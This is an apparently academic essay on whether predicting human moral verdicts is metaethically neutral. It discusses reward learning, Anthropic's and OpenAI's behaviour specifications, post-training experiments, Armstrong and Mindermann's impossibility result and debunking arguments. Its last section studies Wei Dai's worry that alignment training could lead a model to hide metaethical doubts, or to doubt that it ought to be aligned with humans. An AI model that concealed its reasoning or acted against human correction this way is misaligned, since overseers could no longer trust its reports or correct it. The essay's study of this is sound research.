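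### Feedback that nobody has examined

Anyone can inspect the answers in a public benchmark. But in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to maximize reward, people's reactions may go into the reward without anyone asking what they mean. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, complain that the standard way of making such systems moral is "to simply let humans train them or provide feedback on their behavior". Researchers rarely ask whether the training process is appropriate or the feedback suitable.

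Knoks and Slavkovik mention two practical drawbacks. The moral behaviour that a system learns this way cannot be reproduced in new environments, and the system can justify a decision only by reporting that it maximised the reward. They observe that people accept "I thought it was the right thing to do" from someone who serves them a vegan lunch, but would be less willing to accept the same answer from a machine.

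They propose to borrow from metanormative theory, which studies the concepts that ethics shares with other fields concerned with what people ought to do or think. One of its distinctions, on the account they present, is that good and bad come in degrees and allow a neutral middle, whereas right and wrong do neither. A reward is a number, so it behaves much more like good and bad. If developers turn Maya's verdict that Ana did wrong into a penalty of 1 point, a system that maximises its total will still choose the act whenever the act earns 2 points later, although Maya did not say how much benefit would make up for the wrong.

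People can also do the same thing for different reasons. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds fittingly to the situation, while someone who gives the same amount to look good does not. A record of which reply a rater preferred doesn't include the rater's reasons, so nobody can check whether the rater was responding to anything that mattered morally.

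These categories are not entirely neutral. Knoks and Slavkovik say that every action is either right or wrong, though they acknowledge that they have simplified and that theorists disagree. An error theorist will deny the claim, and ordinary speakers call some acts more wrong than others. A designer can still use the categories to decide what to ask: whether the act was wrong, how bad it was, and what counted for or against it. Keeping the answers separate would let a later team see which of them a reward represents.

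### What Anthropic and OpenAI say about ethical words

Companies that build chatbots also write documents setting out how their models should behave. These documents are instructions rather than reports of anyone's moral judgements, but they contain many moral words, and developers use them to shape training.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that it uses words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they normally mean, with whatever status the true metaethical theory gives them. It does not try to settle which theory is true, and adds that the truth may be complicated, since ethics might turn out to depend on people's attitudes or culture, to be expressive, or to be confused.

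Anthropic's use of "good" in its normal sense is deliberately neutral between the main metaethical theories. A realist and an expressivist can both use the word this way while disagreeing about what that sense is, much as a designer can use "true" without adding a theory of truth. This approach assumes that there is a normal sense for everyone to use, which a relativist might question, but Anthropic acknowledges that speakers may not all be referring to one thing.

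Anthropic also wants Claude to bring to moral questions the rigour and humility it would bring to open empirical ones. A realist will welcome the comparison, and a quasi-realist can accept it because they also favour revising moral attitudes in the light of new information. A traditional expressivist may find it misleading, since on their view no observation could reveal which attitude is correct. As advice about open-mindedness, the passage does not assume a metaethical theory, but it would if someone read it as a statement about what moral questions are.

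Anthropic takes positions on ethical questions and does not claim to be neutral about them. For example, it asks Claude not to tell even white lies. Many people think a white lie is sometimes kind, and they will disagree with this rule whatever their metaethics.

The defaults in the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company summarised in *Introducing the Model Spec*, included "Assume an objective point of view" and "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate". "Objective" here most naturally means impartial, as in "an objective journalist", so it does not imply that there are objective moral facts. The defaults do not define what makes an act fair or kind.

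OpenAI also makes commitments about its own conduct in its *Model Spec* (2025). It will not allow people to use its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy", and it promises openness about changes to its models' behaviour, especially those that might affect "fundamental human rights". A realist, a lawyer and an expressivist can all endorse this promise while understanding the phrase differently. The realist might take it to mean rights that people have whatever anyone thinks, the lawyer might look to a treaty to identify the rights, and the expressivist might take the phrase to express a commitment to treating people in certain ways.

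In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour and says it does not want to adjudicate morality in general. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise the August 2026 revision. The summary lists principles on "appropriate relational interactions for teens" and guidance on handling false premises, but no change to the meaning of any ethical word. "Appropriate" is itself an evaluative word, and the summary relies on readers to know what it means.

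These statements take ethical positions without mentioning metaethics. A company that discourages hate and forbids manipulation has decided some moral questions, even if it is reluctant to rule on morality in general. A philosopher could accept a text that omits metaethics about as readily as one that declares neutrality, as Anthropic's does. But declaring neutrality has a practical advantage, because engineers and raters who read the declaration know not to supply a metaethical theory of their own.

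### What later training does to other points of view

A model may learn a neutral target well and then lose what it learned. The later stages of training, known as post-training, make the responses developers want more likely and the alternatives less likely. Dierking and colleagues tested how post-training that favours one point of view affects what a model has learned about the opposite one.

They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions that express opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. They trained separate copies of a model towards each end of six dimensions, which gives 12 runs, and held back about half the questions for testing, including every question about work and family. At intervals they measured three things:

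- the default, meaning how often the model chose the favoured side when the question mentioned no point of view;
- recognition, meaning how often it could tell which answer matched each of the two sides;
- steerability, meaning how often it followed an instruction to answer from either side.

A question counted towards recognition or steerability only if the model succeeded for both sides. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1, one of three models tested, after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the answers it is given.

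| | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the favoured side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

The researchers intended the change in the default. The other losses are more worrying, because the trained models nearly always chose the favoured answer, even when told to take the opposite side. The researchers partly remedied this by giving the models further practice at identifying which answer matched which side. Both abilities returned and most of the default remained, as the final column shows. The practice questions were worded like the test instructions, so the models may have recovered partly because the wording was familiar.

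The loss was also smaller when the models answered in their own words. Dierking and colleagues had another model rate these answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant complete agreement with the requested side and 4 meant balance. For requests to argue against the favoured side, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12. This is still above balance, so the trained models could still argue for a view they no longer selected from a list.

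Disagreement in the training data did little to stop models from defaulting to the majority's side. In experiments with reinforcement learning from human feedback, Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% of the training questions. Under the strongest training pressure, the models chose the majority's side by default on 93% of questions, compared with 92% when the data were unanimous. With 45% reversed, they did so on 70%. This was largely due to the reward models, which, when trained on the 75–25 data, scored the majority's side higher on at least 83% of the new questions in every run. But each training question had only one recorded preference, so the experiments do not show what would happen with a soft label for every question.

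The mathematics suggests that even an accurate reward could lead to the same result. In the standard method, the odds of one reply over another after training are

old odds × e^(β × reward gap),

where β measures how far training lets the model depart from its starting point. Take the two replies to Ana whose 70–30 split gave a reward gap of 0.85, and suppose that the model was equally likely to give either. With β = 1, training produces exactly 70–30. With β = 5, it produces the majority's reply 98.6% of the time, and with β = 10 more than 99.9%. The reward contains the split, but the trained model reproduces it only at one setting.

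These experiments do not involve verdicts about right and wrong, and each configuration ran only once. When Dierking and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on political survey questions, training the model towards either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, the losses were milder. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, and recognition rose from 13% to 33%, perhaps because it started so low. They also did not test whether a model could still estimate how many people hold a view. But a model that can no longer identify which answer a group would give is unlikely to predict that group's verdicts well, so a team should test the model's predictions about Ana again after the last stage of training.

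Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep several points of view in a model's responses. The developer specifies how often each should appear, and training adds a penalty when the actual mix departs from this. In their analysis, the share of each point of view ends up proportional to

(its share without the penalty)^(1 − α) × (its specified share)^α,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the strength of the penalty. If training alone would produce the majority's reply to Ana 98.6% of the time and the developer specifies 70%, then α = 0.5 gives about 93%. Only the full penalty gives 70%. In a preliminary test, the method moved the mix of views on one dimension closer to the specified one while a reward favoured one side of another.

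The developer still has to choose the mix, and Dierking and colleagues do not say how. A 70–30 split taken from a survey is a prediction of what people will say when asked. If the developer used it as the mix, the system itself would tell about 30% of the people who write to it about a case like Ana's that there was nothing wrong with reading the diary.

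## What must be added before a system can act on such a target?

Suppose the team's system can accurately predict what share of any group would condemn any act, however the questions are worded or ordered. Ana asks it whether she may read her brother's diary again. The system correctly predicts that 70% of people would call this wrong, but that doesn't determine whether it should tell her not to do it, report the split, or decline to advise her. Somebody has to supply a rule for deciding how to act on its predictions, and that rule is a normative assumption, meaning a claim about what matters or whose judgement counts.

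### Where prediction and guidance come apart

It is easy to miss that the target is incomplete when the majority is right. Suppose a team in a society that accepts slavery asks 100 free adults about theft, assault, broken promises and diaries, and most of them answer much as people would today. A system trained on these verdicts might have learned what this population would say, or it might have learned which acts are wrong. Then the team asks about a man who sells a woman he owns, and 95 of the 100 say that he did nothing wrong. The system should output 0.05 for "wrong" if its target is what this population would say, but it should condemn the sale if its target is what is wrong. The earlier verdicts fit both targets, so they don't show which one the designers wanted.

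A fairer sample would narrow the gap but not close it. Suppose enslaved people make up 40% of the population and all of them condemn the sale, as do 5% of everyone else. Then 43% of the population condemns it (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1), so a system that followed the majority would still approve of it.

Realists and expressivists who condemn slavery will want the system to depart from its prediction. A relativist who ties wrongness to each society's standard may see less reason for it to do so, but can still oppose slavery by the standard of their own society.

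Klincewicz and Frank (2018), in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, warn that a moral adviser built on anti-realist assumptions would probably preserve the values of its time and place, or its designers' personal values, and so would persuade people only of what they already think. The warning seems to apply to any adviser that presents predicted verdicts as advice, whatever its designers believe about moral facts.

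The same gap has caused harm in systems that were not built to give moral advice. *Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang, 2025) describes an algorithm meant to find the sickest patients in the United States, so that early treatment could reduce later costs. It predicted the lifetime cost of each person's medical care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that it missed more than half of the Black patients it should have identified. Black patients tended not to receive the same care as white patients unless they were much sicker, so their lower costs understated how ill they were. More accurate cost forecasts would not have corrected this, because the algorithm should have been forecasting illness instead.

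### The same behaviour, opposite values

Even a powerful system could not find the missing rule just by observing people and working out what they are trying to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone cannot reveal people's aims. They assume an observer that already knows what a person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn from watching. They represent the person as a pair: a reward function, R, which gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, and a planner, p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person if applying the planner to the reward function produces what the person does.

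Suppose that Maya finds a friend's diary lying open and closes it unread. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for closing the diary | Reward for reading it | What Maya does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Closes it |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Closes it |
| Indifferent: closes diaries whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Closes it |

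In the second row, Maya longs to read the diary and always does the opposite of what would satisfy her. This is a bizarre account of her, but no observation could refute it. Every account of a person has a mirror image of this kind. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) in every situation. The third row leads to a more general conclusion. An indifferent planner ignores the rewards, so it would fit any reward function at all, and behaviour by itself therefore rules out none of them.

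A wrong choice could lead to a much worse result. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this as regret, the difference between the best result a system could have achieved, judged by the true reward function, and the result it did achieve. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever a system does, its regret would be at least half of the greatest possible regret under some reward function that the person's behaviour cannot rule out.

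When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not help here. They measure how simple a pair is by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and they reason roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can work out the behaviour by applying one to the other. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
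2. An absurd pair, such as an indifferent planner with no rewards, takes only a line or two more than the behaviour. So it is about as simple as a pair can be.
3. Turning any pair into its mirror image takes little more than two minus signs. So R and −R come out about equally simple.

The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could build the answer into a language by giving the pair they wanted a one-symbol name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations have short programs, and admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

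Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proof, that any sensible account of a person is more complicated than the absurd ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the sensible account were the simplest, its mirror image would be almost as simple.

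### Which assumptions would break the tie?

People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes. Someone who watches a friend lose at chess assumes that he wanted to win and played badly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. A designer could assume, for instance, that people usually choose what they prefer, or that an action was a slip if the person later regrets it and everyone else calls it a slip.

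Asking people about their own mistakes will not remove the need for such assumptions, because their answers are themselves behaviour that has to be interpreted. The answers are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, much as verdicts on the runaway boxcar change.

Developers who train reward models already make an assumption of this kind. When they use the Bradley–Terry model, they assume that people tend to choose the reply they value more. If raters tended to choose the reply they valued less, the 70–30 split between two replies to Ana would produce a gap of −0.85 instead of 0.85. This is very implausible, but it cannot be ruled out from the votes alone.

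Verdicts are behaviour too, so the problem also applies to the minimal description of Maya. She might say "yes" because she condemns Ana and answers honestly, or because she approves of Ana and always answers the opposite of what she thinks. Requiring sincerity rules out the second possibility. But a team that checks sincerity by asking again in private has to assume that people are more honest in private, since a perfectly consistent liar would pass. This assumption is modest, and no metaethical theory gives a reason to reject it.

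Because the impossibility result is a proof, later work cannot remove the need for assumptions. It can only find ones that are weaker or easier to defend. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one attempt, then under review, which begins with a planner that usually chooses better options over worse ones and then adapts it to match someone with systematic biases. They call this a promising first try. It avoids the mirror image because the designers choose a starting planner that favours better options.

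### Deferring to people, or to people who know more

The simplest rule is to treat the majority's present verdict as correct. A realist can accept this as a rule of thumb where people are generally reliable, but not in the slave society. An expressivist can also adopt it, as an attitude of respect for what most people think. To justify the rule, the realist has to argue that majorities tend to detect moral facts, while the expressivist has to decide how much they care about following the majority when it disagrees with them.

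How much it matters whose preferences a system follows depends on what the system can do. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, see nothing wrong with a personal assistant that follows its user's preferences, as long as it can significantly affect only that user. They would not let one person's preferences govern a system that could shape the future of humanity. They also don't think it is safe for such a system to follow the preferences of humanity as a whole, because people have often accepted terrible things.

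A second possibility is to correct people's factual mistakes before counting their verdicts. Suppose 20 of the 70 who condemned Ana thought she wanted to embarrass her brother, when in fact she feared he was planning to hurt himself. The team could tell them her real motive and ask again, or have the system predict what they would say if they knew. Either way, the result is a fact about people's judgements, so every metaethical theory can accept it. The normative assumption is that the informed verdict should replace the uninformed one. Realists can accept this assumption because true beliefs about Ana's motives make people better judges of what she did. Expressivists can accept it because they approve of revising attitudes in response to new information.

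In the slave society, better information would probably change some verdicts, such as those of people who believe that the enslaved do not mind being sold. It would not change the verdict of an owner who knows exactly what the woman suffers and is indifferent. Chang makes this point with an imaginary narcissist called Adam, who might still care only about himself even if all his factual errors were corrected, his thinking were consistent and his imagination were vivid.

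A realist or quasi-realist may reply that the owner is missing one more fact, that selling people is wrong. But a system cannot correct for ignorance of moral facts until somebody has decided which moral claims to treat as facts. "What people would say if they were fully informed" is therefore neutral only if the information is non-moral.

It can also be hard to distinguish misinformation from influences that merely seem improper, such as the wording of a question. Klincewicz and Frank suggest that anti-realists can hardly separate moral beliefs from biases, because on their view there are no independent facts for a biased belief to contradict. This seems too strong, since an expressivist can call it a bias to let the word "kill" determine a verdict simply because they disapprove of it. But a realist will call it a bias because it leads people away from the moral truth, so the two may disagree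 about which influences to correct.

### Reflective equilibrium

A designer could go beyond correcting factual errors and ask what people would think after reflecting on their moral views as a whole. Reflective equilibrium is the method of adjusting judgements about cases and general principles until they fit together. Suppose Maya believes that nobody should ever read private writing without permission, but also that a father was right to read his daughter's letters when he feared someone was abusing her. She cannot keep both beliefs, so she might change her mind about the father or add an exception to the principle for people in danger. If she adds the exception, she has to reconsider Ana's case, because it now matters whether Ana was worried about her brother.

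In *Taking Moral Intuitions Seriously, but not Dogmatically*, Ronzoni and Valentini recommend this method to people who do not know whether intuitions reveal independent moral facts. Intuitions may only reflect the prejudices of a culture, so nobody should treat them as final. But Ronzoni and Valentini argue that theories which claim to do without intuitions rely on them anyway. When critics object that utilitarianism could justify slavery, utilitarians usually answer that slavery would never in practice produce the most happiness. They would not need to answer if the intuition that slavery is wrong carried no weight. Onora O'Neill derives a principle against coercion from the requirement that everyone must be able to act on a principle at the same time, but somebody still has to judge what counts as coercion.

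Ronzoni and Valentini let intuitions count but treat all of them as open to revision. They give an intuition more weight if many people share it and still hold it after comparing it with rival principles, applying it to hard cases, and asking whether they would have it in someone else's position. The method does not settle whether the intuitions that remain track moral facts or are only judgements that people have long been able to justify to one another.

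This openness makes the method compatible with a wide range of theories. Ronzoni and Valentini note that someone who believes in independent moral truths can use it to look for them, while for a constructivist the method itself justifies a principle. An expressivist can use it to arrive at attitudes they can stand by. Realists and expressivists disagree about what the result is evidence of. If ten isolated societies used the method and all came to condemn slavery, a realist could take the agreement as a sign that they had found a moral truth. An expressivist could welcome the agreement but would explain it by what people have in common.

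The method is less neutral in ethics. A slave owner might hold a coherent set of views on which slavery is permissible. The test of imagining himself as the woman he sold threatens those views, but he may reply that her point of view does not matter, and rejecting that reply takes a moral judgement. Ronzoni and Valentini require principles to be justifiable to everyone who has to live by them. They argue that a person who cannot prove what is objectively right is not entitled to tell those he harms either that he just knows he is right or that morality is an illusion and he will do as he pleases. This is an attractive idea about how to treat other people, but a realist may think that some principles are right even though reasonable people will never all accept them.

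A team could take real respondents through reflective equilibrium and record their final verdicts as ordinary data. If a system simulates the process instead, a designer has to specify where people start, how much each judgement weighs and when the judgements fit together well enough. Armstrong and Mindermann include reflective equilibrium among the proposals that philosophers have left "underdefined and disputed". Ronzoni and Valentini distrust intuitions about far-fetched cases because people agree so little about them. This is awkward for a designer who wants the system to extend human judgement to situations nobody has met before.

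### Discounting what evolution explains

Some judgements might survive reflection only because natural selection made them hard to give up. Dale and Saad adapt an example from Richard Joyce to explain how such an origin could count against a judgement. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. The premises are that selection shaped a moral judgement and that selection does not favour judgements because they are true.

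Local debunking arguments apply to particular kinds of judgement. Philosophers have used them, for example, against the desire for retribution and against favouring our own species. A designer who accepted the argument about retribution would give little weight to the judgement that Ana deserves to suffer for what she did. Global debunking arguments, such as Sharon Street's, apply to moral judgements in general.

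A realist can accept a local debunking argument as a reason to think that people are unreliable about retribution. Dale and Saad think such arguments can also matter to non-realists, even if moral attitudes do not aim at independent facts. Some constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever a person would accept after full reflection. On this view, if someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong would drop that belief on learning how it evolved, then evidence about its evolution is evidence against it. Quasi-realists say that people can be mistaken about morality, so they also have to explain why a debunking argument does not apply to them. A traditional expressivist can simply ask whether they still endorse an attitude once they know where it came from.

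Realists and expressivists respond more differently to global arguments. A realist who accepted one would have no moral knowledge left. Instructing the system to follow whatever moral theory is true would not help, because the judgement that it should follow the true theory would also be in doubt. An expressivist could accept the whole evolutionary story and keep most of their attitudes, provided they can answer Dale and Saad's challenge to quasi-realism. Metaethics therefore matters more for this addition than for the other three, since two designers who accepted the same facts about evolution might disagree about whether to discard all the verdicts.

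Dale and Saad think a system should err towards changing its values too little, because responding badly to debunking arguments could make a safe system dangerous, while responding well would not make a dangerous one safe. For example, a system that learns to discount people's favouritism towards their own species because it comes from tribal instincts might then discount the importance of friends and family for the same reason.

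One proposal is a parliament of AI systems that think in different ways and can act only when most or all of them agree. For example, one member might be a utilitarian, another might believe that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and a third might defend common sense. The members would also hold different metaethical views. To test the parliament, researchers would give it fabricated evidence that evolution explains why people think early death is bad, then ask it to vote on killing someone in return for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would prevent the killing.

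Dale and Saad have not run this test. Members built from the same underlying model might also share its mistakes, so Dale and Saad suggest varying the training data and the design. The parliament is a way to act without choosing a metaethical theory, but somebody has to choose its members and decide how much agreement it needs. It also relies on inaction being safe, which Dale and Saad acknowledge is not true for a car on a motorway.

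### Can a system that acts stay neutral?

Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, argue that what engineers can hope to build depends on their prior metaethical commitments. A realist might hope for a moral microscope, which would detect moral facts that people miss. An anti-realist has to settle for something more like a weather forecast, which predicts how people will judge given circumstances. But they add that the forecast is compatible with every metaethical position, because it only reproduces human psychology. Their argument therefore supports treating the prediction of people's verdicts as a metaethically neutral target. A designer's metaethical commitments matter when the system is meant to improve on those verdicts or make moral judgements of its own.

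Frank and Klincewicz suggest that engineers who want a system that makes moral judgements identify the metaethical views that are easiest to implement. They arrive at anti-realism, combined with the views that moral judgements are beliefs and that these beliefs need not motivate anyone. Hardly any philosophers hold this combination, though some error theorists come close. Frank and Klincewicz admit that being easy to implement does not make a view true. A designer who chooses a view for convenience takes a side in metaethics without any reason to think it is correct.

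Their later paper compares the risks under realism and anti-realism. If realism is true but nobody has a reliable way to find the moral facts, an adviser that claims to have found them may tell people to do terrible things. People would also have no obvious way to tell a discovery from a malfunction. In the slave society, a system that condemned slavery would look broken. If anti-realism is true, they think there is little point in building an adviser, because it would be like an automated food critic whose opinions are a matter of taste. This conclusion is less convincing. An expressivist can value a sensible friend's advice because the friend notices consequences and inconsistencies that the expressivist has missed, and a machine might do the same.

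In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Gordon Worley also compares risks and recommends designing systems to be sceptical about whether moral facts exist. He reasons that trusting an alignment method that fails would be far worse than rejecting one that would have worked. In his example, Alice wants to be the only person who eats cake and Bob wants to be the only person who eats pie, so both could have what they want. But a system that takes the Golden Rule to be a moral fact might conclude that because Alice wants other people to go without cake, she should go without it too, and likewise for Bob and pie. If there are no moral facts, the system has denied them both what they wanted without a moral reason.

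The example shows the danger of being certain about the Golden Rule more than the danger of realism. A realist can be very unsure what the moral facts are, and someone who denies that there are any can still be fanatically attached to a rule. Worley's advice is still good if it means that a system should not act on any metaethical theory as though it were settled. *Moral realism and AI alignment*, by contrast, argues that even people who reject realism should want realists to pursue alignment research based on it, partly because this could help to resolve disagreements that are not really philosophical.

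A designer can also reduce the need for metaethics by giving the system a less ambitious goal. In a 2020 paper, Iason Gabriel distinguishes minimalist alignment, which ties a system to some plausible account of human values and tries to avoid unsafe results, from maximalist alignment, which looks for the correct or best values for a society or the whole world. (Minimalist alignment is unrelated to minimalism about truth.) A realist and an expressivist could both support the minimalist version without agreeing on what would make values correct. They would still have to agree on which accounts are plausible, and most free people in the slave society would have found an account that permitted slavery plausible.

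### Are verdicts the wrong starting point?

Chang thinks designers go wrong before any of these choices, by giving machines non-evaluative substitutes for what people value. She compares this to King Midas, who wanted love, health and happiness but asked for gold. Amazon, for example, wanted to find the best job candidates, and trained an algorithm to look for people who resembled its earlier successful employees. Since most of these were men, the algorithm marked down applicants who mentioned things such as a women's chess club. Chang believes that such substitutes cannot work across a wide range of circumstances, so machines will have to process information about values themselves.

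By this standard, "70 of 100 people said that Ana did wrong" is a substitute, because it is a fact about people, not about right and wrong. Chang's objection is sound if a designer intends to act on the figure alone. But she would get information about values from people's considered judgements, which a team would probably have to collect in much the same way. To treat Maya's judgement as information about values, however, the designer has to endorse it, or at least count it as some reason to condemn what Ana did. An error theorist would refuse, and so would the 30 who disagree with Maya. A neutral record cannot contain this endorsement, so Chang's inputs become available only after someone has made a moral judgement.

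Chang also criticises the assumption that one option must be better than another, worse, or exactly as good. Suppose neither of two charities seems better to you. If they were exactly equal, 100 extra mosquito nets from one would settle the matter, but often the extra nets don't settle it. She calls such options "on a par". In her example, a hiring system rates Arun as more productive and Bing as a more creative colleague, and flags the choice as hard. The committee then commits to valuing productivity more, and the system adjusts its later rankings to match.

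This would improve on a reward model, which has to turn even the hardest choice into a difference between two numbers. But Chang's explanation relies on a contested metaethical claim. She thinks people can give an option new value by committing to it, which a realist who holds that no values depend on anyone's attitudes will deny. She allows that others could use the same four-way comparison and explain it differently, so a designer could adopt the method without her theory.

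In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a related objection to using preferences as a target. A ranking of options leaves out much of what people mean by words such as "kind" or "cruel", and people may have values that they cannot weigh on a single scale. They want each system to follow standards that suit its role, such as general assistant, and that are negotiated by the people affected. A realist and an expressivist could negotiate what an assistant should say to Ana without first agreeing on what "wrong" means.

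Schuster and Kilov (2025) doubt that present methods can deal with moral disagreement. In their view, crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training on a written constitution all fail to give people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept a system's answer to a controversial moral question. Such a reason might be evidence that the answer is right, or the fact that the system reached it through a procedure with legitimate authority. If a system tells everyone that Ana did wrong because 70% think so, the other 30% can fairly object that they have been given neither. Predicting people's judgements more accurately would not help, but reporting the split might, because it would not require them to accept the majority's verdict.

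### Could alignment training teach a model anti-realism?

Even if the designer stays neutral, a model might acquire a metaethical view that nobody intended to teach it. Wei Dai raises this possibility in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (December 2025). He thinks a competent reasoner should be uncertain about metaethics because philosophers have not solved it. If realism might be true, objective morality might sometimes require a system to act against what humans want. An AI that takes this possibility seriously cannot be completely sure that it ought to be aligned with humans.

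Alignment training, however, rewards a model for acting as though it were sure. Dai suggests that training might therefore suppress the reasoning that leads to doubt. The model could adopt a strong form of anti-realism, on which there is no objective morality for its alignment to violate. It might instead profess uncertainty about metaethics without ever applying it to its own values, or keep its doubts and learn to hide them.

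Dai says this idea is recent and he is still unsure about it, and he reports no experiments. The link between anti-realism and obedience is also looser than he suggests. An expressivist can strongly oppose what a developer wants, and a realist can think that an AI ought to accept human correction for now because its own moral judgement may be faulty. But training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so a model could still learn to associate anti-realism with compliance, even if one doesn't follow logically from the other.

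Dale and Saad describe a related risk. A system that has learned to distrust values with a suspicious origin may notice that humans deliberately chose its own values, and that evolution shaped those humans. It could then doubt its alignment for much the same reason that people doubt a belief they got from a pill.

One reader of Dai's post questioned whether a single system needs to do everything. Some systems could study philosophy without aims of their own, others could plan on behalf of people and institutions, and others could follow instructions. The reader was unsure whether this would remove the conflict, but it might at least keep obedience training away from the model that people ask about metaethics.

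A team could look for the effect Dai describes by asking a model, before and after alignment training, whether there are moral facts, how sure it is, and whether its answer has any bearing on its own values. The team should vary the wording, because the model may just have learned which answer raters like. If the model becomes more confident that there are no moral facts, and its training included no new argument about metaethics, the change probably came from what the training rewarded.
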